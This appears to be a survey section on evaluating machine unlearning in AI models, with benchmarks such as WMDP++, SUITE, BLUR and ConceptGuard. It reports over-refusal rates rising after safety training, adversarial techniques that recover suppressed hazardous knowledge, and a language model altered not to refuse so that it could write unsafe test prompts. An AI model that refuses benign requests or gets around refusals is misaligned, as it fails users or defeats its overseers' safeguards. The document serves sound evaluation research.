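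*DualOptim+* reports both safety and over-refusal. It starts from a version of Llama 3 8B that researchers had fine-tuned on everyday instructions, which left it giving safe responses to only 46.4% of harmful requests. After training on a mix of everyday and safety instructions, it gave safe responses to 97.4%, according to Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2. Average accuracy on five general tests rose slightly, from 30.6% to 32.8%. Over-refusal, measured by the refusal rate on XSTest, rose from 0.4% to 28.1%.

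The model went from refusing one of the 250 safe prompts to refusing about 70. Without XSTest, the table would have shown only improvements in safety and utility.

The paper presents its method as reducing exaggerated caution, and the method does refuse less often than two of the alternatives, whose refusal rates were 29.2% and 30.3%. But the simplest alternative, which trains on both kinds of instruction at once, had a refusal rate of 28.0% and was 96.5% safe. The paper's method differs from it by almost nothing in over-refusal and by one point in safety. The safety instructions also teach the model to refuse directly, so the experiment measures how well refusal training works. It can't show that unsafe knowledge has been removed, which is the paper's stated aim.

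### Telling forgetting from refusal and breakdown

Several measures together can separate the explanations for a low harmful-response rate. This table shows what to expect in the clearest cases.

| What happened to the model | Response to harmful requests | Response to ordinary requests | Exam on the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| It forgot the material | Vague or wrong answers | Normal | About chance level |
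| It learned to refuse | Refusals | Normal, or refusals if the habit spread | Almost unchanged |
| It broke down | Blanks or nonsense | Blanks or nonsense | Often about chance level |

Measuring the diversity and perplexity of a model's responses shows whether it still writes coherent text, and counting refusals shows how much of its safety comes from refusing requests. XSTest shows whether the model also refuses safe requests. Multiple-choice exams help because, as with WMDP, the usual scoring leaves the model no way to refuse.

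Real models don't always fit one row. Some write nonsense in response to harmful requests but answer other requests normally, which could be due to forgetting or a learned reaction to the subject. A low exam score doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, so researchers then need a recovery test.

Forgetting may not be a sensible goal for some harmful behaviour. Writing an insult takes no special knowledge, and a model that can write a complaint or a joke already has the skills it needs. It can only learn not to write insults, so refusing the right requests is probably the best available result for this kind of harm. The objection to refusals is much stronger when the harm depends on specialist knowledge that someone could extract.

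### How far to trust the judges

Different judges can give quite different rates of harmful responses for the same model. Three studies tested the original OPT-2.7B on requests from PKU-SafeRLHF. The dataset's own moderation model rated 52.5% of the responses harmful in Yao and colleagues' test, and GPT-4 rated 54–58% harmful in Liu and colleagues'. *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Arora, Gundavarapu and colleagues, 2024) reports only 41%, using a classifier trained on toxic online comments. The studies sampled different requests, which may explain part of the gap, but a classifier trained on toxic comments will also miss harmful advice in polite language. Arora and colleagues' rate fell to 11% after gradient ascent, though they acknowledge that their measure is only as good as the classifier.

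The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on how common harmful responses are. Let t be the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

measured rate = tH + f(1 − H)

Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 3% of harmless ones. If half the responses are harmful, the measured rate is 46.5%, which is close to the true rate. If 1% are harmful, the measured rate is 3.9%, and most of the flagged responses are harmless. Unlearning studies often compare methods with rates between 1% and 5%, where errors like these could easily change how the methods rank.

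There is little evidence on how well judges agree with people. Zhao and colleagues, citing the earlier work that introduced their classifier, say it performs identically to GPT-4 and human annotators. Even if it does so on ordinary chatbot responses, it may not on those of unlearned models, which produce half-finished sentences, strange changes of subject and text that contains alarming words but no usable information. Liu and colleagues' rules count some text with alarming words but no usable information as harmful, while another judge might not.

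The practical remedy is for people to check a sample of the unlearned model's own responses, including some the judge passed. MUBench uses human readers to check for over-refusal but only a classifier for the much larger set of harmful requests. Some newer benchmarks, such as ConceptGuard, also have a judge score how helpful the benign responses are, so that a blank response doesn't get full marks.

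### Image generators

Developers also use unlearning to stop image generators from producing certain content. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three unsafe categories labeled nudity, violent and disturbing. Each forget target is a concept rather than a list of requests and responses.

To create the test prompts, a language model lists 15 general attributes that could describe a picture of the concept, such as surroundings, clothing or action, and then writes prompts for random combinations of one to three attributes. This gives more variety than repeating one sentence with small changes. For the unsafe categories, the benchmark uses a version of the language model modified not to refuse, since the ordinary version might decline to write the prompts.

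The main score, target proportion, is the share of images that still show the unwanted concept. Two other scores cover prompts in several languages and prompts designed to bring the concept back. Lower is better for all three. "Pinpoint-ness" measures how often the generator can still draw other things whose names are close to the target's, so higher is better.

The next table gives the results for the unsafe categories with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, and seven unlearning methods. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over five runs.

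| Method | Target proportion | Other languages | Prompts designed to recover the concept | Pinpoint-ness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| SLD | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AC | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| ESD | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| UCE | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| SA | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Receler | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| MACE | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

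No method comes close to removing the unsafe content. Even Receler, the most effective on ordinary prompts, leaves it in 27% of images, about two fifths of the original rate. With prompts designed to recover the content, the rate exceeds 35% for every method.

MACE shows why the additional tests are useful. It almost halves the proportion of outputs containing the target on ordinary prompts, but does slightly worse than the original generator on prompts in other languages. Its effect seems to depend heavily on the English wording.

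SLD has the best balance in the table, removing about half the unsafe content with only a small loss elsewhere. It steers image generation away from unsafe content without changing the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch SLD off. ESD and SA remove about as much unsafe content but lose most of the neighbouring concepts.

Examples from the harmless categories illustrate this damage. Before unlearning, the generator drew Minnie Mouse correctly 90% of the time. After unlearning Mickey Mouse, it never drew her correctly under four of the seven methods. Unlearning also damaged concepts with no obvious connection to the target. After the generator unlearned Van Gogh's style, its success rate for "Darwin" fell from 90% to between 0% and 60%, depending on the method.

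An image generator has no direct equivalent of a written refusal, but it can break down and produce an empty or garbled picture, which would pass a test that looked only for the target concept. The benchmark therefore checks whether the other things in a prompt still appear when the target concept is gone. One prompt asks for a tabletop in the style of Cézanne with a jug, rosemary and a leather book. In the published example, the original generator draws all four objects, while the SA version draws none of them.

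A separate AI model that can read images does some of the judging. It compares three pictures from the original generator with one from the unlearned generator, all made from the same prompt, and decides whether the concept still appears in the unlearned generator's picture. It can also label the result uncertain or report that the original pictures never showed the concept. That last option matters because a generator can't unlearn a concept it couldn't draw.

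This judge has a measured error rate, unlike most of the judges used for text. On separate collections of labelled images, one such model recognised 82.5% of artistic styles and 83.2% of cartoon characters, with false alarm rates of 4.7% and 1.5%. It therefore misses about one in six images that contain the concept, which makes unlearning look somewhat better than it is. These checks covered only styles and characters, so they are little evidence of how reliably a model would recognise violent or disturbing images, and people often disagree about which images those are.

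### Models that answer questions about images

Some chatbots accept images as well as text, so a harmful request can be split between the two. The question may look innocent without the picture. Tests such as PULSE, in which models must forget celebrities, don't cover this kind of harm.

SafeEraser, a benchmark from 2025, contains 3,000 images and about 28,800 question-answer pairs. It scores both how well a model forgets harmful responses and how well it performs otherwise. Achieving both was difficult with existing unlearning methods, which often made models refuse safe questions as well.

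SafeEraser measures over-refusal with a "safe answer refusal rate", the counterpart of XSTest for questions about images. It also adds a term to the training loss to stop refusals from spreading to safe questions. On two sizes of LLaVA, an open image-text model, this term greatly reduced the rate while keeping the safety gains. Better training can therefore avoid at least some over-refusal.

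## Tests of safe knowledge close to the removed topic

A model that has unlearned dangerous virology should still be able to help a medical student with ordinary virology. Researchers use boundary questions, which are safe questions on a subject close to the removed one, to check that the model still has this knowledge. XSTest has a similar purpose, but it tests whether a model is willing to answer harmless requests rather than whether it knows the answers.

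### Why a broad exam can hide the damage

Most studies of hazardous knowledge measure side effects with MMLU. Its test set has 14,079 questions (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). According to *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), 166 are on virology and 100 on computer security, the subjects closest to WMDP's biology and cybersecurity exams. Together they make up 1.9% of the test.

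Suppose unlearning lowers accuracy in both subjects from 70% to chance level, a fall of 45 points. If every question counts equally, the overall score falls by

(266 / 14,079) × 45 = 0.85 points

so a model that had lost both subjects completely would look almost undamaged. Professional law has 1,534 questions, and a gain of eight points there would cancel the loss. In the original WMDP tests, RMU cut Zephyr-7B's virology score to about chance and its computer security score by 20 points. Those two losses explain less than half a point of the change in its MMLU score.

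Looking at the virology score separately helps only a little, because the questions are introductory and a model can lose points for correct answers. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports that wrong answers are common in the virology answer key, even for simple questions such as identifying the description of a pandemic.

### WMDP++

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, August 2026) introduces WMDP++, which extends WMDP with boundary questions and a harder test of forgetting. To create the boundary questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions into 25 categories per subject, then wrote four new questions for each category, or 100 per subject. Its instructions were to match the depth and style of the originals without including anything hazardous. In biology, this meant concentrating on topics such as evolutionary history and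 the principles of diagnosis.

The harder test of forgetting uses a worst-case score, the model's highest accuracy on the WMDP exam under three kinds of adversarial questioning. Each kind adds input meant to bring out the removed knowledge.

Diamant and colleagues tested RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad on two models. OrthoGrad takes each update that would increase the loss on the forget set and removes the part that would interfere with the retain set. The table gives the biology results in percent.

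| Model and method | WMDP exam | Worst case | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no unlearning | 69.1 | not tested | 60.1 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B, OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B, no unlearning | 65.9 | not tested | 58.7 | 98 |
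| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 28 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 67 |
| Zephyr-7B, OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 36 |

RMU on Zephyr is the clearest example of damage that MMLU doesn't detect. The MMLU score fell by about 1 point and the boundary score by 51. These drops aren't directly comparable because the boundary score started much higher, but after correcting for guessing, the model lost about 3% of what it knew on MMLU and 70% on the boundary questions. Looking only at MMLU's high school and college biology questions would not have revealed the problem either, since accuracy on those fell by just three points.

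In biology, the lower a model's exam score, the lower its boundary score tends to be. No model that scored below 30% on the exam scored above 38% on the boundary questions. SimNPO left Zephyr with the highest boundary score, 67%, but also the highest exam score. The pattern in cybersecurity is similar, with one partial exception. OrthoGrad lowered Llama's exam score to 27.6% and left its boundary score at 57%, though its MMLU score fell by 19 points. These methods mostly don't remove dangerous knowledge without also removing safe knowledge in the same field.

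Methods with similar scores on the ordinary exam can have very different worst-case scores. On Llama, RMU and SimNPO score 25.0% and 26.1% in biology, but their worst-case scores are 28.1% and 60.1%. SimNPO had therefore suppressed most of the knowledge without removing it. Most of the high worst-case scores came from a technique that requires access to the model's weights. With the other two techniques, which use only conversation, all five versions of Llama stayed at about chance in biology. But conversation alone raised Zephyr with ELM from 26.6% to 54.1%, so keeping the weights private doesn't always help.

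The "worst case" score leaves out ordinary questioning, so its name is not quite accurate. Zephyr with SimNPO scored 45.6% on the plain exam and at most 41.4% under the adversarial techniques.

#### How far to trust the scores

A low worst-case score is a good result only if the model still works. In the cybersecurity test, Llama scored 26.6% in the worst case after RMU, but it also scored only 23.0% on MMLU and 25% on the boundary questions, so it could no longer answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. It scored exactly 26.57% under both kinds of adversarial conversation, and so did the SimNPO version, most likely because both models gave the same letter every time.

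General damage is a weaker explanation for RMU's result in biology. Llama's MMLU score fell by 20 points with RMU, but it fell further with SimNPO, and most of the knowledge SimNPO had hidden still came back. The best evidence for RMU comes from Zephyr, where it had the lowest worst-case score in biology and hardly changed MMLU. Diamant and colleagues used published weights for Zephyr but chose the settings for Llama themselves. Better settings for Llama probably exist, because Fan and colleagues' RMU version of Llama 3 8B scored 27% on the biology exam and 60% on MMLU.

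The boundary questions have been checked only to a limited extent. A human expert reviewed the cybersecurity set and found the questions relevant, correct and safe. No expert reviewed the biology set, because this would have taken too much of a specialist's time. Three language models judged it instead, including GPT-5.2, which had written the questions. Diamant and colleagues argue that the good result in cybersecurity shows the procedure works, but a model can be reliable in one field and make mistakes in another.

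The original models' scores are suspiciously high. Llama answered all 100 biology questions correctly, although they were meant to be PhD-level and the same model scored only 75% on MMLU's high school and college biology. The questions may be easier than they look, or the wording of the options may reveal the right answer. In that case, part of the drop after unlearning could reflect a loss of general test-taking ability instead of specialist knowledge.

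With only 100 questions, the margin of error is also large. For a score p, it is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 100)

or 10 points either way when p is near 50%. This is no threat to the finding that RMU cost Zephyr 51 points, but it makes small differences between methods meaningless. ELM's 48% and OrthoGrad's 38% on Llama, for example, are too close to rank with confidence.

A model can score low on boundary questions and still have the safe knowledge. Zephyr with ELM answered 28% of the biology boundary questions correctly when each was asked alone, and 93% when the prompt began with other boundary questions and their answers. ELM had suppressed the safe knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge.

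How much of the loss is a fault is also debatable. Li and colleagues wanted models to keep basic biology but lose expert virology, and the boundary questions imitate expert questions from the same categories. A low boundary score could be acceptable to a developer willing to give up the whole specialism, but not to one who sells the model to hospitals. WMDP++ measures the loss from unlearning but doesn't set an acceptable limit for it.

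### How far the damage spreads

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured damage at many distances from the removed topic. They reduced WMDP's biology questions to 584 topics and, for each topic, ranked up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles by similarity. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote five multiple-choice questions per article, which gave 352,961 different questions. The ranking is automatic and sometimes goes wrong. It sensibly places homologous recombination closest to horizontal gene transfer, but the seven articles closest to Agent Orange include one on blood oranges.

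All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B reduced accuracy most near the removed topics and less further away. With ELM, the loss shrank smoothly with distance, whereas gradient difference and TAR caused large losses at every distance. ELM's accuracy curve was nearly the same on four models, which suggests that the pattern of damage depends more on the method than on the model.

RippleBench's results seem to conflict with those of WMDP++. Rinberg and colleagues found with RippleBench that accuracy fell much less on the closest neighbouring topics than on the WMDP exam, while Diamant and colleagues found with WMDP++ that it fell about as much on boundary questions as on the exam. The difference may come from how the questions were written, since RippleBench uses facts from an encyclopedia and WMDP++ imitates the exam's specialist style. A model that has learned to fail on specialist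 language would do badly on WMDP++ and better on RippleBench.

Rinberg and colleagues offer a related explanation, that unlearning suppresses particular wordings but not the underlying concepts. Their further claim that a model may have unlearned only the exact items used in training is too strong, because WMDP's forget set contains research papers, not exam questions.

#### Knowledge holes

Multiple-choice questions can miss damage that shows up in written answers. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, therefore looked for open questions that an unlearned model can no longer answer. In their definition, a knowledge hole is a question that

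1. is valid and well formed,
2. gets a good answer from the original model,
3. gets a bad answer from the unlearned model, and
4. has no answer in the forget set.

Ko and colleagues searched for test questions in two ways. For questions close to the removed topic, they had a language model take keywords from the forget set and write harmless questions about them. If a harmful text explained how to mix two chemicals, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. For more distant questions, they trained another language model by reinforcement learning, giving it the highest reward when a sensible question made the unlearned model reply with gibberish. They kept only the questions that earned the highest reward, then removed near-duplicates.

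A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually means an incomplete answer or gibberish. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 1 after unlearning. The original models' answers almost never scored that low. RMU's forget set came from WMDP's biology texts, and the other three methods used harmful responses from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Method | Nearby questions | Questions found by the search | MMLU before and after |
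|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5 → 57.4 |

The highest figure for nearby questions, 75.2%, is a fair estimate of how often gradient ascent ruins answers to questions of this kind, because the questions were written without looking at the unlearned model's answers. The highest figure for searched questions, 98.7%, is 74 out of 75 questions that the search had chosen because RMU's model failed on them. It shows that such questions exist and that the failures are repeatable, but it does not measure how often an ordinary user would meet one.

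The topics of the searched questions are more informative than the percentages. RMU failed mostly on questions about viruses, vaccines and related research. For example, its model produced nonsense when asked how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine. The other three methods failed on questions about food, folklore, entertainment and history. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about how to tell whether a mushroom is edible by repeating the word "here". Unlearning harmful responses therefore seems to cause wider damage than unlearning a subject, although the methods and base models also differed.

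The amount of damage also depends on how the model is trained. Most of these tests trained only a small set of added weights. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU, training all the weights at a lower learning rate, the share of nearby questions with the lowest score fell from 38.5% to about 24%, and the share of searched questions with that score fell from 89.4% to about 61%. Two other judge models gave similar figures, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge model.

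These failures were difficult to repair. Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model on the questions it had failed, which raised its average score on nearby questions from 3.5 to over 7. But harmful responses returned for 10% of the forget set with one training loss and for 90% with another. They then added failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. This kept harmful responses at zero, but a new search after each of three rounds found new failures.

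### Questions that mix safe and removed material

Real requests can involve both removed and safe material, as do the combined TOFU questions that Cong and colleagues wrote. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that benchmarks are weak measures of progress partly because they test the two separately. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that they surveyed, 82% used separate forget and retain questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP.

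One test on TOFU combined a question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author in the same prompt. A model trained only on the retained data made up an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to prefer "I don't know" replies refused both. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget questions and scrambles them before they reach the model, scrambled neither question and gave the right answer about the forgotten author. Gradient ascent was the most stable of the three methods measured, but it had started with worse performance on retained authors.

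They made an even smaller change to MMLU, replacing one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is frequent in WMDP's biology texts. The right answer was still there, and the original Zephyr generally did slightly better than before because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU version's score fell 28 points to nearly chance level. So RMU's good MMLU score holds only as long as the questions avoid the vocabulary of the forget set, and a biologist's questions would include it.

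*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), which shares several researchers with the earlier work, turned these experiments into a benchmark. Its MMLU test draws replacement options from a long list of forget-set terms instead of always using the same one. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a smaller drop than in the earlier experiment but still a large one. Accuracy with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than two points. The weakness therefore seems specific to methods like RMU that disrupt a model's internal activity.

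BLUR also combines forget and retain questions for TOFU, WMDP, the Harry Potter novels and RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. It scores each answer by ROUGE-L recall against the original model's answer to the retain question alone. On WMDP, the five methods scored between 0.19 and 0.33 when the retain question came alone and between 0.03 and 0.10 when it came with a forget question. Scores on the Harry Potter and RWKU questions fell by half or more.

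These drops are hard to interpret without a control. Hu and colleagues don't report how the original model scores on the combined questions, and it would probably also lose points, because it may answer more briefly or differently when given two questions at once. Some of the unlearned models also did poorly on the retain questions alone. After gradient ascent on WMDP, the perplexity of the answers to those questions was 108, compared with 1.4 for the original model. The MMLU test is stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself on nearly identical questions.

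Thaker and colleagues also object that a method can pass a test by exploiting its form. They built a filter that replaces any response with a refusal if the question or answer contains a forgotten author's full name. Without any unlearning, it gave the desired result on at least 99.7% of TOFU's questions. An early version of ECO had a less obvious shortcut on WMDP. The testing software introduces each question with its subject, and the MMLU subjects used for comparison had "college" in their names. ECO's classifier had learned to detect that word, and its accuracy fell to 37% when Thaker and colleagues removed the introduction. They recommend that benchmarks include several question formats and keep some questions hidden from developers.

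### Forgetting too little and too much

A single model can fail in both directions, revealing what it should have forgotten and losing what it should have kept. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, published a benchmark in July 2026 called SUITE that looks for both failures around the same facts. It covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each has 25 facts to forget and three kinds of question about them:

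- A direct question names the topic, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart.
- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- An indirect question leaves the name out, such as how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened.

Every question comes in 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them draws it out.

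SUITE has 16 levels of questions that the model should still answer, ranging from those close to the removed topic to those far from it. The closest cover other facts about the shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight. Two more sets test whether the model reacts to superficial features of a question. One copies the form of the forget questions but changes the subject, for example to how long Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. The other reuses their words in a different sense, as in a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, a place on the ocean floor.

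Peleg and colleagues first trained a small Llama model to unlearn the Challenger disaster, to see what simpler tests miss. Their training data was like that of an earlier benchmark, which had only direct questions. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Facts revealed by direct questions | Facts revealed by any question | Correct on other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 | 100 | 44 |
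| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 16 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 0 |

RMU almost succeeded on the direct questions, but all 25 facts were still available in other ways, and the safe facts closest to them were lost. The name itself appeared to trigger the failure, since the model failed whenever "Challenger" was capitalized and behaved normally when it was in lower case.

Better training data helped most of the methods. When Peleg and colleagues trained on SUITE's own set, which includes reverse questions and examples of nearby facts to keep, the model unlearned with gradient difference revealed only 4% of the facts. Its accuracy on everything it should have kept was 45%, up from 24% and close to the original model's 51%. The NPO model forgot much more than before but retained no more. The RMU model still revealed every fact in answer to at least one question. Some of the damage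 that studies attribute to unlearning methods may therefore come from retain sets that contain nothing near the forget set, such as the Wikipedia articles that Li and colleagues used for RMU.

Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, did best. After unlearning all four topics in turn, the small Llama revealed 3% of the facts, and its accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep fell by less than two points. But JensUn++ trains the model to refuse, and SUITE counts a refusal as forgetting. The result shows that a model can learn to distinguish finely between what to answer and what to decline, but it doesn't show that the facts are gone.

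SUITE's topics also have much clearer boundaries than a hazardous subject does. For example, the year of Challenger's first flight is clearly not part of the disaster. To build the same levels for virology, experts would first have to agree on where dangerous knowledge ends, and that may depend on how someone intends to use it. ConceptGuard covers such cases by pairing harmful and benign uses of the same concept.

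## ConceptGuard: harmful and benign uses of the same concept

Kale and Harris released ConceptGuard in August 2026 to test whether a model can stop using a concept harmfully and still use it for benign purposes. It contains 2,583 pairs, each with one harmful and one benign use of the same concept, and covers 68 dual-use concepts such as cybersecurity, encryption and automation. Its pairs keep the same subject and change the purpose, whereas boundary questions move to a neighbouring subject.

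### The argument for pairing

The case for this design has three steps:

1. A safe model stops harmful uses of dual-use knowledge and keeps the benign ones.
2. Benchmarks with separate forget and retain sets can't test for this, because the two sets cover different subjects.
3. A benchmark should therefore pair harmful and benign uses by concept.

Few people would object to keeping the benign uses. Cooper, Bogen and colleagues note that removing all of high school chemistry, for instance, would probably be overbroad. But telling good uses from bad ones requires context that a model often doesn't have. Barez and colleagues point out that a security professional may need the same detailed description of a software weakness that would be dangerous in another context. They suggest controlling who gets access to such knowledge. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 based on whether its responses are safe,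 not on guesses about what the user intends, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The first step of the argument therefore works best for requests whose purpose is clear, as it is in ConceptGuard's published examples.

There is good evidence that separate sets can be misleading. Thaker and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish WMDP questions from MMLU questions, using half of each set, then used it as a filter on the other half. The filter lowered the biology score to 31.7%, close to RMU's 31.2%, while MMLU virology stayed at 49.4%, compared with 25.9% under RMU. It did much worse than RMU in cybersecurity. The filter only recognised the subject of a question, without making the model unlearn anything, and it could not do that if both sets were about the same subject.

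The claim is less true of newer benchmarks. WMDP++, SUITE and BLUR test knowledge close to the forget set or mixed with it. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues wrote documents with overlapping knowledge for *DUSK*, which tests whether a model loses only what is unique to the forget set. These four benchmarks deal with which facts a model should keep. XSTest contrasts harmful requests with safe lookalikes, but it has no forget set. ConceptGuard's contribution is to build the contrast between harmful and benign uses into the unlearning task.

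Pairing by concept stops a method from passing just by recognising the subject, but the harmful and benign prompts still differ in more than purpose. In one published pair, the harmful request is for a program that steals user data and the benign question is about how to protect such data. A model could learn to tell these opposite tasks apart from words like "steal" and "protect". Fraud and disinformation are also among the 68 concepts. A benign use of fraud is hard to imagine, and in practice the benign prompts for such concepts are about spotting or preventing the harm.

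Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, control this more tightly. Each of their 115 sets contains three versions of one task, with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose, at the same level of detail. They test ordinary models, not unlearned ones. ConceptGuard has no ambiguous requests, where dual-use knowledge causes the most trouble.

### How Kale and Harris built the pairs

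The harmful half of ConceptGuard comes from an existing public collection of harmful requests and responses. GPT-5 gave each request a short concept label if the concept could be used for both good and bad ends. It left out concepts that are malicious in themselves, such as bioterrorism, and those where even asking for information could be a warning sign. This produced 6,732 labelled examples.

Two graduate students, one in computer science and one in cybersecurity, independently checked about 1,000 of the labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

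κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.81 would mean that they agreed on about 90% of cases.

The same two students then merged narrow labels into broader concepts. They dropped groups of one or two examples and any example they couldn't agree on, which left 2,583. Cybersecurity is the largest concept, with 302 pairs, followed by social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) with 219 and disinformation with 103. The average concept has 38 pairs.

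For each harmful example, GPT-5 wrote a benign question on the same concept and a response of 180 to 250 words, keeping the structure and style of the harmful response where possible. The students reviewed 15% of these, about 387, to check that each one kept the concept, served a constructive purpose, contained no harmful instructions and made sense. GPT-5 rewrote the ones that failed. Agreement between the reviewers was high, with a kappa of 0.88, but kappa doesn't measure how many examples were good.

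The 2,583 harmful responses are the forget set and the 2,583 benign ones are the retain set. GPT-5 also wrote one test question for each response, designed to draw out a similar response without copying the original's wording.

### Six scores and contextual separation

Kale and Harris use three scores for forgetting and three for utility. Each forgetting score has a counterpart on the benign side.

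| Score | What the model is given | What is measured |
|---|---|---|
| HarmMem | The first 64 tokens of a harmful training response | ROUGE overlap with the original continuation |
| HarmQA | A harmful request | ROUGE overlap with the training response |
| HarmScore | A harmful request | A judge model's rating of harm |
| HelpRet | The first 64 tokens of a benign training response | ROUGE overlap with the original continuation |
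| HelpQA | A benign question | ROUGE overlap with the training response |
| HelpScore | A benign question | A judge model's rating of helpfulness |

All six scores run from 0 to 1. The judge is GPT-5.4, which sees only the question, the response and written instructions. For harm, the instructions reward any refusal and also give a low score to incomprehensible text. For helpfulness, incomprehensible text gets a very low score.

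With the first version of these instructions, the judge's agreement with the two students averaged only 0.44 on 200 responses. The students suspected that the judge was comparing responses with the examples in its instructions instead of assessing them. Kale and Harris removed the examples, and agreement rose to 0.72 on 200 new responses. That is decent, but the judge could still misrank two methods with nearly the same score.

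The main result is contextual separation. For one concept c, it is

Sep(c) = HelpScore(c) − HarmScore(c)

and the overall score is the average over all concepts, weighted by their number of questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives

RMU: 0.52 − 0.21 = 0.31

gradient ascent: 0.22 − 0.08 = 0.14

A model that answers everything fully scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that prints only blanks scores 0 − 0 = 0, so neither extreme is rewarded. However, subtracting harmfulness from helpfulness lets a gain in helpfulness offset an equal increase in harmfulness. A model with helpfulness of 0.90 and harmfulness of 0.50 would score 0.40 and beat RMU, though few developers would release it.

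Another problem with the overall score is that it doesn't use the pairing. Every concept has as many harmful questions as benign ones, so the weighted average equals the average helpfulness minus the average harmfulness, and shuffling the benign questions among the concepts would not change it. Suppose a model handles 80 of 100 harmful requests safely and answers 60 of the 100 matching benign questions well, with each scored as 0 or 1. Separation is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, but the model could get both halves right in anywhere from 40 to 60 pairs.

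Uppaal and colleagues avoid this by counting a set as safe only if the model responds safely to all three versions of the task. By that measure, GPT-5.4 did better than Llama 3.1 8B, although the two had similar average safety. ConceptGuard's pairs would allow the same kind of scoring. Currently, the pairing affects what the models train on and the results for individual concepts, but not the main score.

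### Results

Kale and Harris first fine-tuned each model on both halves of the data, then applied one of four unlearning methods: gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, SimNPO, RMU, or UNDIAL. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with separation calculated from the two judge scores.

| Model | HarmMem | HarmQA | HarmScore | HelpRet | HelpQA | HelpScore | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
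| Original | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| UNDIAL | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Gradient ascent forgets the most but also loses most of the benign material, even though it trains on the retain set at the same time. The other three methods keep much more of the benign material. SimNPO repeats less of the harmful text than RMU does, but the judge rates its responses as more harmful. Apparently, SimNPO removes more of the original wording but less of the content, so a benchmark that used only ROUGE would have wrongly ranked it ahead of RMU on forgetting.

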